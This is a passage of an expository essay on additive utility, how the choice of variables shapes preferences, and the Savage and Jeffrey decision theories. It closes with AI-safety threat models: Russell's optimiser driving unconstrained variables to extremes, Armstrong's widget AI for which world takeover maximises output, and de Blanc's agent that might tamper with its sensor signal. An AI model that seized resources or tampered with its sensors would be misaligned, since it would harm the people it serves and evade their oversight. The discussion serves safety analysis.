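The economist Gérard Debreu proved the main theorem about additive rankings of certain outcomes in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, proves a slightly more general version. It assumes that at least three variables matter, meaning that changing that variable alone sometimes makes an outcome better or worse. It also assumes that the range of each variable is connected, like an interval of lengths or prices with no gaps. A continuous additive utility then exists exactly when the ranking meets these conditions:

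- It compares every pair of outcomes, and if a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c.
- It is continuous, so if a is better than b, outcomes close enough to a are also better than b.
- If two outcomes have the same value of some variable, replacing that value in both of them with another never changes which is better.

With only two variables, these conditions are too weak. Suppose a café owner values each cup at 1, each saucer at 1, and each matching pair at an extra 1. More cups or more saucers are always better, so each variable is preferentially independent of the other. Four saucers without a cup are worth 4, as are one cup and two saucers. One cup and eight saucers are worth 10, as are three cups and four saucers. If f(c) were a score for c cups and g(s) a score for s saucers, then

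f(0) + g(4) = f(1) + g(2) and f(1) + g(8) = f(3) + g(4).

Adding these equations and cancelling gives f(0) + g(8) = f(3) + g(2), so eight saucers alone would be as good as three cups and two saucers. But the first is worth 8 and the second 7. For two variables, the theorem therefore needs an extra assumption, the Thomsen condition, which requires that whenever the outcomes within each of the first two pairs are equally good, the outcomes in the third pair are too.

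The theorem doesn't cover variables with only a few values either. Gonzales points out that standard theories of additive utility rule out applications where some variables are discrete. Wakker notes that the exact conditions for finite sets amount to an infinite sequence of axioms, which nobody can test in a straightforward way. For a set as small as four coloured and marked objects, however, we can check directly whether suitable scores exist.

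A theorem that the economist W. M. Gorman proved in 1968 reduces the number of independence checks that larger lists require. It applies to two sets of variables that overlap without either containing the other, such as {size, location} and {location, price}. In Keeney's restatement, if both sets are preferentially independent of all other variables, then so are their union, their intersection, the part of each that lies outside the other, and those two parts together. In this example, independence therefore also holds for size, location and price separately, and for {size, price}. With ten variables in a row, checking the nine neighbouring pairs is enough, instead of all 1,022 sets that leave out at least one variable. Keeney proves that the same rule holds for utility independence.

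Under Debreu's conditions, the additive utility is unique except for its unit and zero, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A ranking alone normally determines much less, since squaring positive utilities doesn't change their order. *Separability* therefore suggests additivity as a reply to economists who think that only the order of utilities is meaningful, though the reply depends on the list of variables staying the same.

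### The same utilities with different variables

Suppose a collector gives an object 2 points if it is green and 1 point if it is marked 1. Let C be 0 for blue and 1 for green, and let D be the mark, either 0 or 1. Let G be 0 if C and D match (bleen) and 1 if they differ (grue). Her utility is u = 2C + D.

| State | C | D | G | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue object marked 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
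| Blue object marked 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green object marked 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Green object marked 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

If we list only C and G, the same utilities are u(0, 0) = 0, u(0, 1) = 1, u(1, 0) = 3 and u(1, 1) = 2. Among blue objects she prefers grue, and among green ones she prefers bleen. No scores for C and G could add up to these numbers, because a score for G would make the same value of G better for both colours. Nor would it help to square the utilities or take logarithms, since the reversal is in the ranking itself. The formula in the new variables is

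u = 3C + G − 2CG,

and its last term makes the value of a match depend on the colour. The collector hasn't changed her mind about any object.

Additivity has a quick test like the one for probabilistic independence, with sums in place of products. Two of the three variables are additively independent exactly when the third divides the four utilities into pairs with equal sums. The match pairs 0 with 3 and 1 with 2, so both sums are 3, and colour and mark are additively independent. The mark gives sums of 2 and 4, so colour and match are not. The colour gives sums of 1 and 5, so mark and match are not either. Under her preferences, colour and mark are therefore the only additively independent pair, whichever variables we start from.

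Another collector might give 2 points for green and 1 for grue. The utilities, in table order, are then 0, 1, 3 and 2, and they pick out colour and match as the variables. Different people's preferences can therefore select different variables for the same objects.

If we know only the ranking, additivity is too easy to satisfy. If someone ranks eight states without ties, we can number them from 0 for the worst to 7 for the best and write each number with three binary digits. The digits are three yes-or-no variables, and each combination of their values occurs exactly once. The rank is 4 times the first digit plus 2 times the second plus the third. So any ranking of the eight states without ties is additive over some list of variables. The same method works whenever the number of states is a power of two.

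Gambles make the claim harder to satisfy, because preferences over gambles fix the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. The utilities of 5, 2, 1 and 0 for the combinations of health and wealth can be split into two pairs in three ways, with sums of 5 and 3, 6 and 2, or 7 and 1. The two sums are unequal in every split, so no two-variable factorization makes this person's utility additive.

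Recoding also weakens the reply to economists who accept only rankings. Suppose someone has three investments whose gains or losses are x, y and z, and she ranks outcomes by the total, T = x + y + z. Replace x with x′ = T³ − y − z. The new variables x′, y and z determine T and therefore x, and they can still take any combination of values. Their sum, x′ + y + z, is an additive utility for the same ranking, but it equals T³. Under the old utility, raising the total from 0 to 1 is as big an improvement as raising it from 1 to 2, while under the new one the second step is seven times as big as the first. Debreu's theorem applies to both lists, so the utility is unique only once someone has chosen the variables.

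### Caring about only one variable

A utility function divides the states into groups of equal utility, so it is a variable. Anyone with a utility function therefore cares about only one variable, which is how good she considers the state. For the collector who likes green and a mark of 1, this variable has four values and determines which object she has. For someone with broad interests, it could depend on almost everything. We can't distinguish a saint from a miser or a stamp collector by saying that each cares about only one variable in this sense.

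Limiting the number of values a variable can take gives the claim some content. "She cares about only one yes-or-no question" implies that she sorts all outcomes into at most two levels of preference, which is false of most people. But the limit still allows any yes-or-no question, including one that would take a book to state.

The more useful restriction is to fix the list of variables first, for reasons that don't depend on the preferences in question. The claim then means that only one variable on the list matters, in the sense used in Debreu's theorem. We can test this by changing each of the other variables and seeing whether she ever minds.

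Whether a variable matters to someone depends on what else is on the list. Suppose someone cares only about colour. If the list is colour and mark, the mark doesn't matter to her. If the list is mark and match, both matter, because changing either while holding the other fixed changes the colour. Her attitude to the mark is the same in both cases, but we hold the colour fixed in the first and the match fixed in the second.

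### "All else equal"

*Everything else being equal* (van Benthem, Roy and Girard, 2007) traces the formal study of such comparisons to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in the early 1960s. Philosophers call them ceteris paribus preferences, from the Latin for "other things being equal". The paper distinguishes this meaning from "other things being normal", which allows for exceptions. Under the second meaning, someone can prefer coffee to tea and still choose tea when the coffee is poisoned.

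Sven Ove Hansson, another philosopher, gives an example that Boutilier and colleagues quote. Hansson told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He was comparing tables that did not differ much in height, wood, price and so on, and didn't mean that any round table would be better than any square one.

In *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996), Hansson derives preferences between general descriptions, such as "round" and "square", from preferences between complete alternatives, such as individual tables. Many pairs of tables fit the two descriptions, and not all of them are relevant. According to a review of the paper, a "representation function" selects the relevant pairs, and "round" is at least as good as "square" if the round table is at least as good as the square one in every selected pair. The derivation therefore requires both this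 function and the person's ranking of tables.

The computer scientists Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman specify the relevant pairs with an equivalence relation, which divides the outcomes into groups whose members count as equal in other respects. The published version of van Benthem's paper, *Modal Logic for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, follows them. When the outcomes form a product, two outcomes usually go in the same group if they differ only in the variable under discussion. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle 1991) uses preferences to give a meaning to the goals of planning programs, because goals alone don't determine what to do. For example, a program with the goals of a warm house and a small heating bill also needs a measure of how much warmth is worth a higher bill.

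For the collector with u = 2C + D, whether "a mark of 1 is better than a mark of 0, all else equal" is true depends on what "all else" includes. If it is the colour, the sentence is true, since changing the mark from 0 to 1 raises her utility from 0 to 1 for blue objects and from 2 to 3 for green ones. If it is the match, the sentence is false, since among grue objects the one marked 0 is worth 2 and the one marked 1 is worth 1. If it is everything else, including both colour and match, no two objects differ only in their marks, so there is nothing to compare.

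A list that includes total cholesterol and both of its parts has the same problem, because no two patients could differ only in the total. A modeller who uses equivalence relations doesn't need a full product, but must still say which differences count.

### CP-nets and utility graphs

Boutilier and colleagues designed CP-nets for people who can compare outcomes but can't easily assign numbers to them. The modeller draws an arrow from one variable to another if the value of the first affects which value of the second the person prefers. Each variable has a table that lists the person's preferences among its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. For ten yes-or-no variables with at most two incoming arrows each, the tables have at most 40 lines in total, while a direct ranking would have to order 1,024 outcomes.

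In one of their examples, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. She wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup, so there is an arrow from soup to wine. Her statements rank all four dinners, from best to worst:

1. fish soup with white wine
2. fish soup with red wine
3. vegetable soup with red wine
4. vegetable soup with white wine

Fish soup with red wine comes above vegetable soup with red wine because they differ only in the soup.

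If we give these dinners utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the numbers are the same as the collector's utilities in terms of colour and match, with soup corresponding to colour and wine to match. The mark corresponds to a new variable, whether the wine suits the soup. With soup and suitability as the variables, utility is 2 points for fish soup plus 1 for a suitable wine, and no arrow is needed. Here the variable that combines two others looks like the natural one, because the diner wants a wine that suits the soup, and a list of soups and wines doesn't show this directly.

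But the list without the arrow, which makes the diner's utility additive, also makes her simple comparisons less informative. The statements "fish soup is better" and "a suitable wine is better", each with the other variable fixed, don't determine whether fish soup with red wine is better than vegetable soup with red wine, because these dinners differ in both soup and suitability. The original statements do rank them, because the wine is the same in both.

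Bacchus and Grove's graphs represent utilities in numbers. Suppose a balcony is worth more to someone by the sea and a parking space is worth more outside the city, but for any fixed location the values of the balcony and the parking space simply add up. Balcony and parking are then conditionally additively independent given location, and utility has the form

u = f(balcony, location) + g(parking, location).

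In the graph, lines join location to balcony and to parking, but not balcony to parking. Bacchus and Grove prove that every utility function has a graph that represents all its conditional additive independences and no others, which is not always possible for probabilities. They also prove that utility is a sum with one term for each maximal group of variables that are all joined to one another.

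Their graphs can leave out simple structure. If u = f(x, y) + g(y, z) + h(x, z), each pair of variables generally interacts, so the graph is a triangle, the same as for a utility function with no structure. If each variable has ten values, three tables of 100 numbers are enough to specify u, but someone using only the graph would need a table of 1,000. Bacchus and Grove cover this case by defining a generalized form of additive independence for overlapping groups of variables.

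Both CP-nets and Bacchus and Grove's graphs start from a product of variables. Boutilier and colleagues identify outcomes with complete assignments of values to the listed variables. Some outcomes may be unavailable to the person choosing, but her preferences still rank them. Ranking a soup that the kitchen has run out of is reasonable, but ranking a blue object marked 0 that is not a match is harder to understand, because no such object could exist.

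Economists such as Debreu and Gorman assume a full product, meaning that preferences rank every combination of the variables' values, even if some can't occur. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, object that comparing impossible things seems nonsensical. They think economists overlook this problem because products are much easier to handle mathematically. They instead obtain additive utilities for certain feasible sets, including sets of consumption plans in which what someone can consume later depends on what she uses now. For gambles, Bacchus and Grove cite a theorem by Peter Fishburn that additive independence still implies an additive utility when some combinations can't occur. So additivity doesn't require a full product, though it always requires a list of variables.

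### What stays the same under recoding

The table describes the collector with u = 2C + D, except for its last row, which is about someone who cares only about colour.

| | Colour and mark | Colour and match | Mark and match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best object | green, marked 1 | green, marked 1 | green, marked 1 |
| Expected utility of an even chance of the best or the worst | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Is utility additive? | yes | no | no |
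| Variables with one value that is always better, all else equal | colour and mark | colour | none |
| Variables that matter to someone who cares only about colour | colour | colour | mark and match |

The ranking of objects and the expected utilities of gambles don't depend on the choice of variables, because calculating them requires only the states, their utilities and their probabilities. But whether utility is additive, what "all else equal" holds fixed, and whether a variable is relevant all depend on what else is on the list.

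### Is a good list of attributes a discovery?

Even so, people seem to think in attributes. Boutilier and colleagues mention a shopping website that asked customers for "all else equal" preferences between features, and customers could understand the questions without training in decision theory. Analysts also use attributes for large decisions. Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* describes a six-attribute study of the development of Mexico City's airport. It gives conditions under which a utility function is additive or multiplicative. There are only as many conditions as attributes, and an analyst can check them by asking about trade-offs between two attributes at a time, or gambles over one. If the conditions hold for a list the analyst wrote beforehand, she has learned something about the client that could have been false.

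*Separability* defends additivity in a more ambitious way. If someone has a basic desire for happiness, a world should be better for her when she is happier in it and everything else she cares about is the same. *Separability* argues that if her preferences don't have this form, the attributes on the list don't represent all her basic desires, which is a reason to look for a better list. For example, a person may prefer steady pleasure to pleasure that rises and falls from day to day. Her preferences are then not additive over each day's pleasure, but this may be because she also has a basic desire for steadiness.

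This is often good advice, but a missing attribute is too easy to find. The person in our example has a utility of 5 for having both health and wealth, 2 for health alone, 1 for wealth alone and 0 for neither. We can add a third attribute, whether health and wealth match (she has both or neither). If she gets 3 points for health, 2 for wealth and 1 for a match, and we subtract 1 from the total, we get those four utilities. Suitable scores exist for any four utilities, so their existence here is no evidence that she has a basic desire for health and wealth to match.

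With the extra attribute, the possible combinations of values also no longer form a product, just as when we list the match along with colour and mark. Someone who has the same pleasure every day can't have more today while the other days and the steadiness stay the same. So on the longer list, we often can't improve one thing while holding fixed everything else a person cares about, as the defence of additivity assumed we could. Mongin and Pivato's results don't help here, because they require an open feasible set, in which each number can change slightly by itself.

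Replacing an attribute can work better than adding one, as when we describe dinners by soup and suitability instead of soup and wine. The new list still allows every combination, and it explains the diner's choice of wine without an exception for vegetable soup. If it also predicts what she orders when the kitchen adds a third soup, the modeller has good reason to think the list captures what she cares about. But this is a discovery about the diner, and another guest might like red wine best with every soup. That guest's preferred answer to "Does the wine suit the soup?" would change with the soup, so soup and wine would be the better list.

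## Preferences defined without a fixed list of variables

A diner can rank four complete dinners without deciding whether to describe them by soup and wine or by soup and suitability. Likewise, the collector can assign the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 directly to the four objects. The formulas 2C + D and 3C + G − 2CG are two ways of writing the same four numbers, and neither has to be treated as more basic.

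### Utility on whole states

The usual justification for such numbers is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which give each outcome with a known probability. Besides ranking all lotteries consistently, a person must meet two conditions:

- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
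- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, replacing A with B as a prize never makes a lottery worse.

Her ranking then matches the expected values of a utility function, which is unique except for the choice of unit and zero point. The outcomes can be complete states of the world, and the theorem holds whether or not those states form a product.

Without variables, however, the collector needs a separate utility for every state. A partial description also has no utility of its own. If a dealer offers her "a green object", she can't look up its utility, because she doesn't know the mark. Unlike the theorem's lotteries, the dealer's offer doesn't come with probabilities.

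### Savage's states and outcomes

Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive a person's probabilities, as well as her utilities, from her preferences. He distinguished states of nature, which she is uncertain about and can't control, from outcomes, which she cares about. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state of nature. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella leads to a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable wet one if it rains. The value of an act f is

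U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states of nature s. The utility u depends only on the outcome.

This already divides the world into two variables, the state of nature and the outcome. Savage also needs them to combine freely, because his theorem requires preferences over every function from states of nature to outcomes. The philosopher John Broome calls this the Rectangular Field Assumption. With two kinds of weather as states and three kinds of stroll as outcomes, there are 3² = 9 acts, and one of them leads to a miserable wet stroll whatever the weather.

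The acts form a product too, with one variable for each state of nature. An act's value is a sum with one term for each variable, so it is an additive utility. Savage's best-known axiom, the Sure Thing Principle, is a form of preferential independence. It requires that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome does not change which act is better.

Many people violate this principle in an example by the economist Maurice Allais. One of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn. The first option pays nothing for ticket 1, $2,500 for tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 for the rest, while the second pays $2,400 for every ticket. Many people prefer the second option but switch to the first if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either. We can defend them by treating "nothing, after turning down a sure $2,400" as a different outcome from "nothing". But Savage's theorem then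 requires them to have preferences over acts that produce this outcome even when no sure $2,400 was available.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same tension with drinks. Lemonade is better on hot days, so the outcome must be "lemonade in hot weather" for its utility not to depend on the weather. But then some act must lead to lemonade in hot weather even when it is cold. The weather is now part of both the state and the outcome, so some states can't be combined with some outcomes.

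Even if they do, there may be several ways to choose the outcomes. In *State-Dependent Utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out that Savage's "unique" probabilities depend on which outcomes count as constant across the states of nature. Suppose the pound will be worth either $1 or $2 tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between receiving £1 only at the lower rate and receiving £1 only at the higher rate. If a pound has the same value for her at both rates, she must consider the two rates equally likely. But she prefers receiving $1 only at the lower rate, where it is worth £1, to receiving $1 only at the higher rate, where it is worth 50p. If we treat dollars as constant instead, the same preferences give the lower rate a probability of two thirds. The exchange rate and an amount in pounds describe the same situations as the exchange rate and an amount in dollars, so the beliefs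 we attribute to her depend on which of two equivalent descriptions we use.

We can avoid choosing a constant outcome by letting utility depend on the state of nature. Each term of the sum is then P(s) × u(f(s), s), and preferences determine only the product. A term of 2 could be a probability of 0.5 times a utility of 4, or 0.2 times 10. State-dependent utility therefore gives up Savage's way of separating beliefs from tastes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) accepts this loss in its model of an AI assistant. The assistant learns a single value for each act from a person's choices, such as whether to refund a customer, and that value need not split into beliefs and tastes.

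### Jeffrey's desirability

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed the division in 1965 by treating acts, states of nature and outcomes all as propositions. A proposition is something true or false, such as "it will rain" or "I will take an umbrella", and we can think of it as the set of worlds where it is true. Its desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true:

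Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are ways for p to be true, exactly one of which must hold if p does.

Suppose the collector's utilities are 0, 1, 2 and 3, with the earlier probabilities 0.56, 0.14, 0.24 and 0.06. A green object has mark 0 with probability 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8, so "the object is green" has desirability 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2.

| Proposition | Probability | Calculation | Desirability |
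|---|---|---|---|
| Green (C = 1) | 0.30 | (0.24 × 2 + 0.06 × 3) / 0.30 | 2.2 |
| Blue (C = 0) | 0.70 | (0.56 × 0 + 0.14 × 1) / 0.70 | 0.2 |
| Bleen (G = 0) | 0.62 | (0.56 × 0 + 0.06 × 3) / 0.62 | about 0.29 |
| Grue (G = 1) | 0.38 | (0.14 × 1 + 0.24 × 2) / 0.38 | about 1.63 |

All fifteen propositions that are true of at least one of the four objects have a desirability, even irregular ones like "anything but a blue object marked 0", and we didn't have to call any variable basic. The desirability of receiving some object or other is 0.8 whether we divide the possibilities by colour (0.3 × 2.2 + 0.7 × 0.2) or by match (0.18 + 0.62).

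Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, notes that Savage's theory lacks this feature, which is called partition invariance. She adds that people can't consider every way of dividing up the possibilities, so their choices depend on the questions they ask. Her example is Masha, who has given up her religion but still plans lunch by asking "meat or dairy?" instead of "spicy or not?", and may choose a different meal as a result. Aronowitz thinks that some of Masha's old values survive in that question. Jeffrey's theory shows that an ideal reasoner doesn't need privileged variables, but a person with limited time may still need them.

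The mathematician Ethan Bolker found conditions under which preferences between propositions fit Jeffrey's formula. He restated and interpreted the result for philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy two further axioms. One of them, averaging, requires that if p and q can't both be true, "p or q" ranks between them, or level with both if they are equally good. For example, grue includes one object worth 1 and one worth 2, and its desirability is 1.63, which lies between the two.

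The other axiom, impartiality, is about a test for equal probability. Suppose p and q are equally good, r is better, and no two of them can be true together. If p is less probable than q, then "p or r" is better than "q or r", because r makes up a larger share of its probability. So if the two combinations are equally good, p and q are equally probable. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result for every suitable r. Jeffrey admitted that he included this axiom because the theorem needs it. In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) objects that the explanation of the test already assumes expected utility, but finds the same fault in one of Savage's axioms.

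### Propositions that always divide further

Bolker's theorem also requires the propositions to form an atomless algebra. We must be able to combine them with "and", "or" and "not", and divide every proposition that could be true into more specific ones. Propositions about the four objects alone don't meet this requirement, because we can't divide "a blue object marked 0" any further. We could meet it by adding an endless series of coin tosses that the collector doesn't care about, which would leave her desirabilities unchanged.

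In an atomless algebra no proposition describes a world completely, so a theory of preference doesn't need a set of whole states, let alone a product of variables. Broome considers this an advantage. One of Savage's outcomes was a refreshing swim with friends, but the swimmer might get cramp and might then drown, so how good the swim is depends on how likely these things are. Broome allows that complete possible worlds could be outcomes whose value doesn't depend on beliefs, but thinks a theory shouldn't take such outcomes for granted.

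Every desirability therefore mixes probability and value. With the first box of objects, the collector prefers grue to bleen. With the second box, described earlier, the four states have probabilities of 0.06, 0.14, 0.24 and 0.56. Bleen is then worth 1.68 / 0.62, or about 2.71, while grue is still worth 1.63. Her utilities for the four objects are the same as before, but bleen is worth more to her because a bleen object is now probably the green one marked 1.

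### Two sets of beliefs for one ranking

Someone who sees only a person's ranking of propositions can't fully undo this mixing. According to Bolker's uniqueness theorem, if probabilities P and desirabilities U fit the ranking, so do

P′ = P × (cU + d) and U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d),

provided that ad − bc is positive, the new probabilities add up to 1, and cU + d is positive for every proposition. With a = 3.2, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 0.2, the collector's preferences have a second representation.

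| State | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue object marked 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.112 | 0 |
| Blue object marked 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.168 | 2.67 |
| Green object marked 0 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.528 | 2.91 |
| Green object marked 1 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.192 | 3 |

Both representations rank all propositions in the same order, with green above grue, grue above bleen and bleen above blue. But green has a probability of 0.30 in the first and 0.72 in the second.

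In the second representation, colour and mark are no longer probabilistically independent. Independence would require 0.112 × 0.192 to equal 0.168 × 0.528, but the first product is about 0.02 and the second about 0.09. Utility is no longer additive in colour and mark either. Another permitted choice of numbers gives the four states probabilities of about 0.063, 0.171, 0.559 and 0.206, which make colour independent of the match instead. So a ranking of propositions doesn't need privileged variables, but it may not be enough to identify them either.

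In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker traces the theorem to a two-dimensional space of measures. Its axes are probability and probability times desirability, but we can choose other axes, much as we can rotate the axes of a map.

Savage's theory determines more than Jeffrey's because it uses more comparisons, including some between gambles that couldn't exist. Jeffrey's probabilities become unique if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. We can also add the person's own judgements about which propositions are more probable, as James Joyce suggests. That seems reasonable unless one thinks, as many economists have, that only preferences can be observed.

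### Good news and good actions

Desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, which can differ from the value of making it true. Learning that an object is grue instead of bleen raises the collector's expected utility by about 1.34. But if she has a bleen object of unknown colour and makes it grue by changing the mark, she gains 1 if it is blue and loses 1 if it is green, for an average gain of about 0.81. If she changes the colour instead, the average gain is about 1.61, so the value of making an object grue depends on what stays fixed.

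Broome describes a case where this matters. You and your twin each act nice or nasty. You get 5 if you are both nice, 1 if you are both nasty, 7 if only you are nasty, and 0 if only you are nice. If your twin is 90 per cent likely to act as you do, acting nice has a desirability of 4.5 and acting nasty 1.6. But your act doesn't influence hers, and you get more by acting nasty whatever she does. Broome thinks this counts against the theory as a guide to decisions but not as an account of which news is good.

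*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post comparing Savage and Jeffrey, separates the framework from the rule for choosing within it, so someone can use Jeffrey's propositions with a rule that considers only what an act causes. The post favors Jeffrey's framework for agents that are part of the world they reason about. That framework lets them assign probabilities to their own acts, and doesn't require them to rank acts such as starting a nuclear war with a coin flip.

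### Reductive utility

In 2020 Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, used Jeffrey's framework to criticise a view he called "reductive utility". *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* gives it three tenets:

- The worlds that an agent has beliefs about are physical configurations of the universe.
- Its preferences are a utility function on these worlds.
- A computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy.

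The first tenet includes a factorization, because Demski describes the worlds by basic physical statements that, like Wittgenstein's elementary propositions, are logically independent and together determine everything. If someone cares about beauty or consciousness, her utility function must include a procedure for detecting them in arrangements of quarks. In Jeffrey's framework, she can have beliefs and preferences about tables, people and quarks without first defining some of them in terms of others.

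Demski's argument against the third tenet uses a button that an agent can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can calculate the utility of every possible history, because after any number of days without a press, the agent might still press the button later. But the agent's expected utility can be easy to calculate. For example, if the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on, its expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a press, and −6 after two.

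Vanessa Kosoy agrees in a review of the post that basing preferences on microscopic physics is a real problem, because an agent's theory of physics may change. But she thinks Jeffrey's framework only hints at a solution. Demski would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their desirability, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves well. She also thinks there is no need to give up utility functions, because one can define utility on a large-scale description of the world that includes people, and let the agent learn finer physics as a refinement of it. Demski doubts that people's values fit any single large-scale description.

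Kosoy also questions how often expectations are easy to calculate when the utility isn't. Suppose someone picks a random computer program on the first day, and the agent presses the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. A program can calculate the chance of a press on any given day, but no program can calculate, to any desired accuracy, the chance that the agent ever presses the button. Demski's example therefore depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. Her objection seems right, but it is about computation and leaves his case against basic physical variables largely intact.

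### Cartesian frames

Savage's theory separates a person's acts from the rest of the world. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant proposed treating this as one of many possible boundaries. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for an agent, a set of options for its environment, and a function that gives a possible world for each pair of options. We can write it as a matrix, with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns.

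| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always take an umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never take one | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take one only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take one only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

An agent that must choose without knowing the weather has only the first two rows. Each world appears once in them, so the frame is a factorization of the four worlds into umbrella and weather. An agent that can look outside first has all four rows. Its frame has eight cells for the same four worlds, so it isn't a factorization.

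An agent controls a fact if one of its options guarantees the fact and another prevents it. Both agents control whether they have an umbrella, but only the second controls whether its choice matches the weather (an umbrella if it rains, none if it doesn't). An agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it has an option that acts like the first when the fact is true and like the second when it is false. Only the second agent can observe whether it rains. Garrabrant proves that no agent with a non-empty environment can both control and observe the same fact.

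We can treat the first two rows as basic options and the last two as policies built from them, or we can equally well treat "match the rain" and "don't match it" as basic and build the other two from those, as with colour, mark and match. We can also swap the rows and columns, so that the weather becomes the agent. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) identifies these matrices with Chu spaces, which mathematicians already used to study many other structures, and defines transformations between frames.

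Garrabrant calls a frame a way of conceptually carving up the world rather than a basic feature of it. A realist can object that whether someone has two options or four is a fact. A person in a windowless room can't choose to take an umbrella only if it is raining, so a frame that gives her this option is wrong. Garrabrant can agree and still say that many frames are right. If a couple share an umbrella and a raincoat, we can treat either partner, or both as a team, as the agent, and all three frames can be accurate.

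The realist might instead look for a physical boundary, such as the senses and muscles through which a person interacts with her surroundings. If we know everything that passes through them, we may learn nothing more about events outside her by looking at events inside her. This is a good reason not to consider the boundary arbitrary. But checking this requires comparing variables inside the boundary with variables outside it, so someone has to list those variables first.

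### When an agent changes its variables

Recoding the variables leaves the collector's preferences unchanged. Translating preferences is harder when the new variables aren't a recoding of the old ones. Suppose an agent wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

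A programmer could avoid the crisis by defining utility over the agent's sensor readings, which don't depend on its model of the world. De Blanc rejects this because people want the agent to change the world, and it might tamper with the sensor signal instead. He proposes a map that assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the expected utility under its distribution. He also uses a second map in the other direction, and chooses the pair so that each model, when translated, matches the other's state transitions and observations as closely as possible.

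In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It wants to stand at the right end, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of his program matched each end cell, and the cell next to it, with its old counterpart, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would have given the new middle cell a utility of about 0.5, which is harder to interpret.

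De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also depends on the agent having the same sensors and movements in both models, since these link the old cells to the new ones. If two states play exactly the same role in a model, a map that swaps them scores as well as one that doesn't, as in the argument from relabelling. Nothing in the method ensures that it preserves differences that don't affect predictions. Suppose a collector wants a genuine painting, and the agent's sensors can't distinguish it from a perfect forgery. A map could merge the two without making predictions of observations any less accurate, even though the collector cares about the difference.

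John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls a related difficulty the pointers problem. People's values concern things in their own models of the world, many of which they never observe directly, such as a distant friend's happiness. A program that tries to help has to find what these things correspond to in the world, or in its own model. Raising a person's estimate of her friend's happiness isn't enough, because she wants the friend to be happy even if she never finds out.

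Accurate prediction won't necessarily solve this. In the earlier example of images drawn from Z₁ and Z₂, a program that uses the rotated variables U and V predicts the images just as well. If a person cares about Z₁, the program can calculate it as (U + V)/√2, but it can't learn from the images that this is the mixture she means. Jeffrey's framework lets her state a preference about Z₁ without calling Z₁ basic, but the program still has to work out which of its own propositions she is talking about.

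## Safety arguments that assume a list of variables

If designers can't specify everything a person cares about, they may give an AI an objective that covers only part of it. In a well-known warning about such objectives, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considers a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He argues that it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. He compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

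The numbers k and n depend on which variables we list. But describing the world with different variables doesn't make an AI safer, so any real danger must have a description that doesn't depend on the list.

### Ordinary targets and unusual values

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Russell's claim isn't obviously true. He imagines an AI that could make 10 widgets with conventional methods, 15 with efficient ones, 30 with new inventions, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry and 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. If its goal is to make as many widgets as possible, taking over the world is its best option. But if its target is 15, efficient methods are enough, and it seems to have no reason to disturb anything else.

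Armstrong then argues that even a modest target can be dangerous when production varies by chance. Suppose the AI's reward is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. Its expected reward is

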